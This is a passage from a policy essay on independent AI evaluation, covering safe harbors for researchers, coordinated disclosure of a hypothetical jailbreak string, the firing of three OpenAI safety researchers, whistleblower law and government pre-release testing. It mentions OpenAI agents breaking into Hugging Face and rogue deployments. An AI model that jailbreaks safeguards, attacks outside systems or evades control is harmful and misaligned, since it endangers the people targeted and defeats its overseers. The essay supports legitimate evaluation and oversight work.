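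Deep access doesn't always lead to a useful public report. The two people in the monitoring pilot could read OpenAI's code, but readers learned less from their summary than from METR's review of the Anthropic section, which needed far less access. A company that wants its own staff to find and fix problems might reasonably prefer the pilot, but an outsider deciding whether to trust the company would learn more from the review.

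### When a conclusion expires

Staufer and colleagues want auditors to say what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training, a change in one of the system's components, or a new use. Few readers think to ask whether a report is out of date, because it looks the same a year after publication.

Findings about the past last longer than findings about safety, which can go out of date before anyone reads them. What the agents wrote on July 11 won't change, although new transcripts could change its interpretation. METR's Frontier Risk Report came out in May, about two months after its assessment window closed, and warned that rogue deployments would probably become much more robust in the coming months. By July, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Until it does, the first report is best used as a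 record of how things stood in early spring.

METR's review of the Anthropic section has the clearest limit because its conclusion covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It does not apply to a stronger successor, even if Anthropic uses the same argument again. The monitoring pilot went out of date fastest. OpenAI was already expanding the system while the evaluators tested it, and published changes and unverified repairs followed before the summary appeared.

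An evaluator can prevent a lot of misuse of a result by stating in the conclusion when it expires. In the invented example of a model that refuses 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons, the conclusion could say: "This figure applies to the version on sale on June 1, with the filters then in use. It expires after six months, or sooner if the company trains the model further, changes a filter or gives the model new tools." A hospital or school that relied on the figure would then know what to ask whenever the company announced an update.

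## Protecting researchers from bans, lawsuits and dismissal

METR and Redwood had OpenAI's permission to read the Hugging Face transcripts. An independent researcher who finds a serious flaw through an ordinary account has no agreement with the company, and may lose the account or receive legal threats. Employees who work with outside evaluators can lose their jobs.

### What a company can do

The quickest penalty is an account ban. A 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, argued that AI companies often didn't explain how they enforced their terms and gave users no formal way to appeal. Many researchers need the same account for other work, so fear of a ban can be enough to stop a project.

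A company could also sue for breach of contract, since everyone who opens an account accepts its terms. It might struggle to show that the testing cost it anything, but a researcher without an employer's legal department could give in long before a court ruled.

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans access to a computer without authorization, and both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't violate the act by opening it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal, alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

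Copyright law separately bans getting around technical locks on protected works. A company in a lawsuit can also subpoena people who aren't part of it, using the court's power to demand their documents or testimony.

Employees can lose money as well as their jobs. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

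### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith research from lawsuits, account bans or both if the research meets stated conditions. In the Knight Institute post, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and six colleagues asked AI companies to make two such promises voluntarily.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest. Researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service, and follow the established practice of reporting security flaws to the company before publishing them. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would agree not to close or restrict researchers' accounts. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't stop an automated system from banning them.

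Both promises would cover any flaw, including any output that the company's terms prohibit. Companies' existing safe harbors mostly covered conventional security problems, so a researcher who found a way into other people's accounts could have more protection than one who got a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb.

The difficult part is deciding who counts as a researcher. The legal promise doesn't require deciding this in advance, because researchers would justify their conduct afterward, in court if necessary. But a ban happens immediately, and the company sees only the requests. Someone sending 30,000 prompts to find a rare failure may look just like someone copying the model by distillation. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies expand their researcher access programs, with impartial review of applications, or that independent third parties review suspensions that seem unfair.

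Reviewing applications gives researchers certainty, but it takes time and favors people at universities. Reviewing only disputed bans takes less work and is open to hobbyists, but anyone banned is locked out until someone rules on the dispute. A company could reasonably do both, requiring registration for large or dangerous tests and deciding everyone else's appeals within a few days.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests and attacks on its model if the tester reported the flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so researchers couldn't know beforehand whether they would be protected.

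### What company rules allow in 2026

Researchers still depend on each company's permission. OpenAI's terms of use ban bypassing its safeguards, so anyone relying on the 2024 wording should first check that it is still in OpenAI's disclosure policy and ask the company in writing which document takes precedence. A researcher without individual authorization from Anthropic must read the scope of its bounty or disclosure program before sending the first prompt.

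The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in the autumn with METR, Apollo Research and others protect only the organizations that signed them.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans getting around technical locks. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and security researchers won one in an earlier round. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for a similar exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including problems such as bias.

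The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). An official said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal wasn't a judgment on it. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, said the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and might be better handled by legislators or another agency, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, had supported the request.

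The refusal did limited damage, because an exemption would have removed one legal threat but wouldn't have stopped a company from banning the researcher. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the Office also clarified that common AI research techniques alone don't violate Section 1201. These include using "jailbreak" prompts to get past a model's safeguards and opening a new account after losing the old one because of testing. That reading should carry weight, but courts don't have to follow it, and the company's contract may still forbid both techniques.

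Petitions for the current round were due on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters must comment by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. The Office's overview names only one class, on repairing computer programs, so researchers have to check the full notice of October 28 to see whether AI testing is among the others. If nobody petitioned for it in time, the next chance of an exemption is probably in 2030.

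### Reporting a flaw that several companies share

In coordinated flaw disclosure, a researcher privately reports a problem to everyone who can fix it, gives them a deadline, and then publishes. The practice comes from computer security. In 2025 Longpre and his co-authors proposed adapting it to AI, with a standard report form, company programs that accept reports of all kinds of flaws, and a central body that passes each report to every affected company.

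Suppose a university researcher finds that a string of nonsense words can make three companies' models answer questions about chemical weapons. It works in 40 of 50 tries on company A's model, 31 of 50 on B's and 12 of 50 on C's.

| Step | What she does | What protects her | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Reads each company's rules, records versions, dates, prompts and success rates, and stops when she has enough | A disclosure program, if it covers model flaws | A ban before she has finished |
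| Report | Writes to all three on the same day | The companies' promises not to sue, or a go-between who withholds her name | One company treats the report as a confession |
| Deadline | Sets one date for everyone, and says what would change it | Dated letters showing that she acted in good faith | A company stalls or threatens to sue |
| Publication | Publishes her results and the companies' replies, but not the string if it still works | A legal safe harbor, or failing that her university's lawyers | A claim for breach of contract |

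She needs the success rates because the string doesn't always work. If an employee of C tries the string five times, there is about a one-in-four chance that it never works, and C may then reply that it can't reproduce the problem.

Writing to all three at once also matters, because if she told only A, A's fix might reveal the trick to attackers while B and C were still exposed. But each additional recipient could leak the trick, so she should send the string itself only to named security staff.

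Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A company can change a filter in days but may need months to retrain a model, so 90 days would usually be enough for a temporary fix. With a single deadline, C cannot delay the warning to everyone else by not replying. She should publish sooner if criminals are already using the string, and she should never offer silence in exchange for money, which would look like extortion. She should also read the terms of any bug bounty before accepting it, because some require the researcher to keep the flaw secret.

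Protection is weakest at the start, when a researcher is still testing. To learn that a flaw affects three companies, she has to test it on all three, and a safe harbor at one does not protect her from a ban at another. A central body could reduce this problem by asking the companies to run the test themselves.

### Whether a safe harbor protects the wrong people

Brundage and colleagues want both governments and developers to create safe harbors for auditors as well as researchers. They say the protection should be targeted at good-faith safety research and auditing, should depend on auditors following established best practices, and shouldn't leave a "liability gap", meaning harm for which nobody is liable.

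The risk that criminals would pose as researchers is a weak objection to the legal promise, because a company or court would look at the conduct afterward, and someone who sold a jailbreak to fraudsters wouldn't qualify. Criminals also have less reason to care about a ban, since they can use stolen accounts, so the present rules discourage honest testers most.

The objection applies more strongly to the technical promise. A chemist testing safeguards and a terrorist may send the same first hundred questions. If the company had to finish a review before closing an account, the terrorist would gain time. The company should be free to suspend the account first, as long as someone independent reviews the case quickly. For subjects such as nerve agents, it seems fair to protect only people who registered beforehand.

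The other objection is that injured people would have no remedy. A company's promise can't cause that problem, because the company gives up only its own claims. If the researcher's test exposed a stranger's medical records, the stranger could still sue her.

A law that blocked every lawsuit over good-faith research would also block claims by outsiders whom the research harmed. If a model in the UK AI Security Institute's July hacking test had wiped a real company's files, such a law would have left the company to pay for the damage. Legislators can avoid this by blocking only the developer's claims, such as breach of its terms. Similarly, a law could protect auditors from a developer angry about a harsh report while still letting customers sue over a careless report they relied on.

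The condition about best practices is harder to apply outside auditing. Contracted evaluators have AEF-1, but a teenager who stumbles on a flaw has probably never heard of any standard. For such people the conditions should fit on one page. They would have to use their own accounts, not touch other people's data, report the flaw before publishing, and stop once they have shown the problem.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

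Neither of the promises Longpre and colleagues proposed would stop a subpoena. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized the plan, although none was a party to the case.

One was Encode, which, according to a California Assembly analysis, co-sponsored SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He called this intimidation and said Musk didn't fund Encode. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, described similarly broad demands.

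Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was behind its critics, and that such subpoenas are a routine part of litigation.

OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for questions about Musk's money but much less convincing for messages about a state bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. A judge can narrow or cancel an overly broad subpoena, but the recipient has to pay a lawyer to ask for this. Companies could promise not to seek researchers' unpublished work or sources unless a judge first finds them relevant. Researchers should assume that a court may read their messages.

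### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes what led to the firings. On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, on the app Signal.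 About a week later, OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says that OpenAI had authorized the contact and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal.

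OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It says their use of Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for their dismissal. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. They said OpenAI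 has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and an employer can fairly object to disappearing messages because they make it impossible to check what someone said, though Korbak calls them standard security practice in Silicon Valley. But OpenAI hasn't identified any secret that any of the three revealed. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox, so it is unclear what she did wrong. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold details from the researchers themselves, and Balesni has invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns.

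Outside evaluation suffers whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. An engineer who knows about a faulty monitor can't tell which conversation with an evaluator would get her fired, because OpenAI hasn't explained which one got Korbak fired. The three researchers asked OpenAI to publish clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi treats those rules as a key early test of the company's intentions. Good rules would name the approved channels, require a record of what people say there, and protect employees from being fired for honest answers given through them.

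Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, on October 29. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked for a promise not to fire people who share safety information, and set a deadline of November 13.

### Whom whistleblower law covers

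California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who report violations of the law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, added protection for some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the level of protection depends on a person's job.

| Who reports | California law, including SB 53 | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
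| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Legal violations, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Violations, security weaknesses and substantial dangers |
| Any other employee | Legal violations only | The same as above |
| Contractor | Nothing | The same as above |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing | Unclear |

Legal violations include breaches of SB 53's own duties, such as the ban on misleading safety statements, so any employee can report those. The protection for warnings about danger is narrower because it covers only catastrophic risks. These must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading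 control. An employee who feared that criminals would direct a model to attack hospitals wouldn't be reporting a catastrophic risk under this definition, however many people might die. New York's law protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects covered employees who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. METR and Redwood aren't on that list, so even if Korbak's account is entirely correct, SB 53 probably didn't protect talking to METR.

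Korbak and Balesni might have a better argument based on the concerns they both raised inside OpenAI, where Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. An employee who sues must show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the person anyway. This helps employees, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. But Korbak and Balesni would first have to show that they had reported a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, and a warning that future models may be harder to monitor might be too general.

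SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must send the reporter a monthly update and share the reports with directors at least every quarter. A court can order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues, and can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. These powers probably deter companies more than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large".

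An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected contractors, but the Assembly's analysis shows that legislators removed that protection. This is a serious gap because companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior. According to the Institute for Law & AI, evaluation organizations also get no protection for making a report or helping a government investigation.

The federal bill would close part of the gap by protecting current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. Grassley tried to fast-track the original bill in late September, but it was still pending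 on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The bill might still leave some outside evaluators unprotected. An evaluator that a developer pays for testing could qualify as an independent contractor, but METR refuses fees to protect its independence, and a court might decide that an unpaid evaluator isn't a contractor. Congress could remove the doubt by naming evaluators in the bill. Until it does, they have to rely on their contracts, which should forbid the developer from suing them or ending their access for reporting a danger to the government.

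## Keeping a wider research community able to work

Besides protection from bans and lawsuits, independent researchers need cheap queries, models that developers keep available long enough for someone to repeat a study, and access to word probabilities or model internals. They also need computing power, and funding that doesn't come from the companies they study.

### Why a few evaluators can't do it all

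In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their best access to a handful of organizations, most of which look for catastrophic risks. None of OpenAI's four agreements focuses on racial bias, on children who use chatbots for company, or on answers in Swahili. Independent researchers do study these topics. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and his co-authors list models' weaknesses in languages with little training text among the flaws outsiders had found.

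The favored evaluators also resemble each other. Bak-Coleman complains that they share staff and donors, and people who talk mostly to each other tend to worry about the same risks. If these evaluators are all wrong about which risk matters most, nobody else has the access to show it.

The main counterargument is that developers can safely give deep access only to a few outsiders, because they can screen the staff of ten evaluators but not ten thousand researchers. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used even ordinary API access to work out details of a model's design, extract its training data and copy it by distillation.

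That is a good reason to restrict weights and helpful-only models, but a lot of research needs neither. In Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment, more queries and larger probes helped more than seeing the model's internals. A developer that can't show a researcher the internals can still offer more queries, whether or not it also hosts embedded evaluators.

### Free credits and their conditions

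Anthropic and OpenAI both give researchers credits to spend on queries. The terms are in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) and on OpenAI's program page.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credits | $1,000, more in rare cases | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months |
| Subjects | AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Alignment, fairness, effects on society, misuse and others |
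| Models | The standard public ones | Any public one |
| Decisions | Monthly, with no reply to rejected applicants | Every three months, then up to four weeks for the credits to arrive |
| Attacking safeguards | Usage policy still applies | Usage policy still applies; researchers can appeal a suspension |

A $1,000 grant pays for the 30,000 answers needed to catch a one-in-10,000 behavior only if each answer costs less than about 3.3 cents. That may be enough for short replies but not for long agent tasks. METR's investigators used about $400,000 in credits in six days at OpenAI, equal to about 400 of these grants.

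Neither program includes unreleased models. Anthropic reserves those for "a very limited number" of testing partnerships.

Anthropic's rules on jailbreaking favor people with contacts. A grant holder who attacks Claude's safeguards faces the same enforcement as any customer. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. Everyone else can apply to the company's bug bounty. Harsh critics of Anthropic are less likely to have such a contact. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, so it understandably doesn't explain rejections, but rejected critics can't tell whether their views were a factor.

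OpenAI is much more generous to scientists who use its models than to people who study them. In July 2026 it offered 100,000 academics a year of access roughly equal to its $200-a-month plan. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) noted that the program is for mathematics and the sciences in general, and that it doesn't provide the weights and training data that AI researchers have asked for. A computer scientist could perhaps get a place and use it to study ChatGPT, but OpenAI's ban on automatically extracting output would rule out most large tests.

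### When the model disappears

OpenAI gives its models two kinds of names. A general name such as "o3" always points to the latest release, so the model can change in the middle of a study. A dated name such as "gpt-4-0613" refers to a version that stays frozen until OpenAI removes it, with at least three months' notice and often six. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* describes this policy as part of a review in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models graded what OpenAI disclosed about o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025.

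Peer review often takes longer than three months. Suppose a student measures how often a model gives Spanish speakers bad medical advice and submits her paper in March. In April the company announces that it will remove that version in July. The reviewers' questions arrive in August, when no one can rerun the test. The company may say, perhaps correctly, that its new model does better, but nobody outside can compare the two.

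Anthropic offers certain retired models "in special cases", at the normal price and through a separate form. A promise to keep every public version available to researchers for two years after retirement would be more useful, because researchers could plan around it. Without that promise, they can save every prompt, answer and setting so that others can at least check the analysis. Developers could also help by publishing their own test materials. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI no credit on this point because OpenAI hadn't released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its tests of safeguards.

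### Looking inside open models

Researchers who need a model's word probabilities or internals mostly turn to open-weight models. Goyal and colleagues trained their lie detectors on four of them, and the 56 models in AuditBench are all versions of Llama. Nobody can withdraw a model that researchers have already downloaded, which also solves the replication problem. Researchers who attack a model on their own computers also don't risk having a company close their accounts for it.

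But results from an open model may not apply to a closed one. The four models in the lie-detection experiment differed from each other, so we can only guess how Claude or GPT would behave. An open model also comes without the system prompt, filters and tools of a commercial product. Researchers who use open models depend on companies that can stop publishing weights at any time.

Large open models need more hardware than most university departments own. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), runs such models on shared machines. A researcher sends a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change, and the system runs the program and returns the results. The system can host only models whose developers have released the weights, so researchers can't use it to study the internals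 of the strongest closed models.

### Public computers and other people's money

The main public program in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computers, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, which will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply the computers.

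Most of this public effort supports AI as a tool for science. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. The money will pay for coordination, training and teaching, and partners will contribute to the computers. Georgia Tech's new Nexus supercomputer reserves at least 90% of its capacity for researchers across the country, who apply through peer review. CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer* lists uses from drug discovery to robotics. NAIRR's official goals also include AI interpretability, security and trust, so a study of how models fail could qualify, but it would compete with work on fusion and new medicines.

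Public programs don't make researchers fully independent of developers either. Government Executive (2026) names OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among NAIRR's partners, so someone planning a critical study of OpenAI should find out who is supplying the resources. The CREATE AI Act, a Senate bill, would write NAIRR into law and include structured access to AI models. According to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, senators from both parties have reintroduced it, but Congress hasn't passed it.

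Developers have more to spend. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says the company has committed more than $250 million to outside science through 2027, while NSF's operations center and hubs total $135 million. Private donors could pay for work that developers won't. METR's $71 million in commitments is about twice what the NAIRR center will get in five years, and $71 million would fund 710 grants of $100,000. Small grants take more work to assess, and donors favor certain subjects, but 710 teams would cover many harms and languages that a single evaluator can't.

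### What happened to social media research

Social media researchers have already lost access to a platform they were studying. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, to study how advertisers chose their targets. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying the extension broke its privacy rules and citing its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement allowed for good-faith research.

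The bans also cut the team off from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for following how posts spread. Two years later X, formerly Twitter, ended free API access for academics, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle to everyone (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X still sold comparable data for $5,000 a month or more. Many researchers had built years of work on tools that the companies could withdraw at will. AI companies can withdraw free credits and access to retired models in the same way.

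By 2024 the EU had created what Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, call the first legal right of independent researchers to platform data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers services with at least 45 million users in the EU and gives researchers two routes:

- For public data, they apply to the platform itself. This has been possible since 2023.
- For non-public data, such as moderation records, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can order the platform to share. This route opened in October 2025.

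In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children.

### What the European right fixed

Researchers now have recourse when a platform refuses them data. The European Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests for public data. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access (Stravato Emes, 2026, *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*).

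In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data for research on the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the ruling lets researchers sue in their own country. Timing also matters, because the nonprofit had lost an earlier case by waiting too long to sue.

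In July, X promised eligible researchers free API access and agreed to change its terms so that they don't forbid scraping public data. It must also submit to an outside audit (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). The NYU team had no comparable right in 2021.

### What it didn't fix

Access to non-public data is still slow and hard to get. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19 for failing five of seven conditions. They couldn't prove that they worked at universities because their documents were in the wrong language. They concluded that an application is in effect a legal case brought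 by an institution, and that researchers should involve lawyers and data security staff from the start. This makes applying difficult for universities with few such staff and impossible for hobbyists.

By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* notes that the Irish regulator, which oversees most of the large platforms, had not yet ordered any of them to share data.

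The data may also be incomplete. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the platforms' research APIs left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed. Researchers need an independent way to notice such gaps, and a browser extension like the one Facebook objected to is a good one. Replication is also a problem, because the contracts for sensitive data will probably stop researchers from showing it to reviewers.

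From January 2027 the right will apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on August 31. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect outside researchers to be able to request OpenAI's data on risks to elections, health and minors. They doubt that the designation clearly covers ordinary chats that don't search the web. X's promise on scraping suggests that OpenAI might have to relax its ban on automatic extraction for eligible researchers. But most of what ChatGPT produces is a private answer to one person, so it is unclear how much counts as public data. A right to data also wouldn't keep an old model available or excuse a researcher who had jailbroken a new one.

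### Signs of lost independence

Fear of being banned can stop enough projects that a research community loses its independence, even if no one is banned. Researchers rarely publish papers about projects they dropped, but an anonymous yearly survey could find out how many had abandoned a study, softened a conclusion or avoided a company because they feared a ban, and whether the number was rising.

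Other signs are easier to see from outside. Research topics may drift toward whatever the free credits cover. More papers on jailbreaking a company's model may have a co-author who works there, since close collaborators can get exemptions from the rules. Critics may publish only on open models, while studies of the strongest products come from people with company contracts.

The share of applicants a company rejects would also be informative. X's 4.7% acceptance rate became public because the Commission investigated. Anthropic discloses roughly how many people apply for its credits, but not how many it approves or how many approved applicants later publish findings unflattering to the company.

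## Working through government institutes and shared bodies

Independent researchers who annoy a developer can lose their accounts, and hired evaluators can lose a client. A government institute risks less, because taxpayers fund it and its findings can go directly to people with power over the company. The most active institutes are AISI in the UK and CAISI in the United States. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

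### What a government can add

A publicly funded institute doesn't have to depend on fees, but its budget can be small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute has. METR received more than $10 million in contributions in 2024. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, the US center's annual budget would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits.

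For some questions, classified knowledge matters more than money. With the model that supposedly refuses 99% of chemical weapons requests, a private chemist can judge whether an answer is correct, but an official who has read intelligence reports may also know which step a particular group is stuck on, and so whether the answer would help it. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, gives regular feedback on the work. The public may never see results that depend on classified information.

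An institute that tests several companies' models can compare them. AISI found that, for some kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to get past its safeguards as the other. A developer that tested only its own model couldn't know whether its safeguards were relatively strong or weak.

Officials can also pass findings on quickly, while a nonprofit would first have to ask for a meeting. The UK government says that AISI's results inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

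### From delivery to feedback

Government testing of AI models began as a voluntary arrangement. According to AISI, companies agreed at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England that governments should test their models before release. The US agreements of August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. They provide for access before and after release and for joint research on testing methods. NIST said that the US institute would work closely with the British one on its feedback to the companies. By the end of 2024, the two institutes had published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

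CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

A fuller description of the work itself is in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024:

1. Before the model arrives, AISI designs and reviews its tests and drafts the report, including the kinds of claims it expects to make. This saves time later. It also makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterward.
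2. The developer provides the version it plans to release and a helpful-only version. AISI also wants to be able to switch off the safeguards and fine-tune the model.
3. The developer's staff explain the safeguards and share their own test results, so that AISI can check its results against them.
4. AISI gives the company and the exercise code names and restricts information to a named list of people.
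5. Automated tests come first. If they produce something worrying or surprising, experts start probing the model by hand.
6. AISI compares the results with those of other models or of people, either experts or beginners depending on the risk.
7. AISI reports to the developer before the release, so that the company can still change its safeguards.

AISI asks developers not to log its tests and tries to explain its results without revealing its full method. In 2024, it said it was still working out with companies how much to share.

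The US executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access, which leaves little time for testing. AISI estimated that automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, that a standard test with some manual work takes another one to two weeks, and that the most thorough kind takes several weeks. If all three ran one after another and the first two took two weeks each, two days would remain for the most thorough test.

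One solution AISI considered is to do most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but small differences between models can matter. After its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint that did better on hacking tasks and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. An agreement should therefore specify what happens if the developer changes the model after the test.

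### The GPT-5.5 case

In April 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was unusually good at hacking. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI still planned to release a version to the public, relying on training the model to refuse harmful requests, a monitor that blocks risky answers, account bans, and a program that limits the more dangerous abilities to vetted users.

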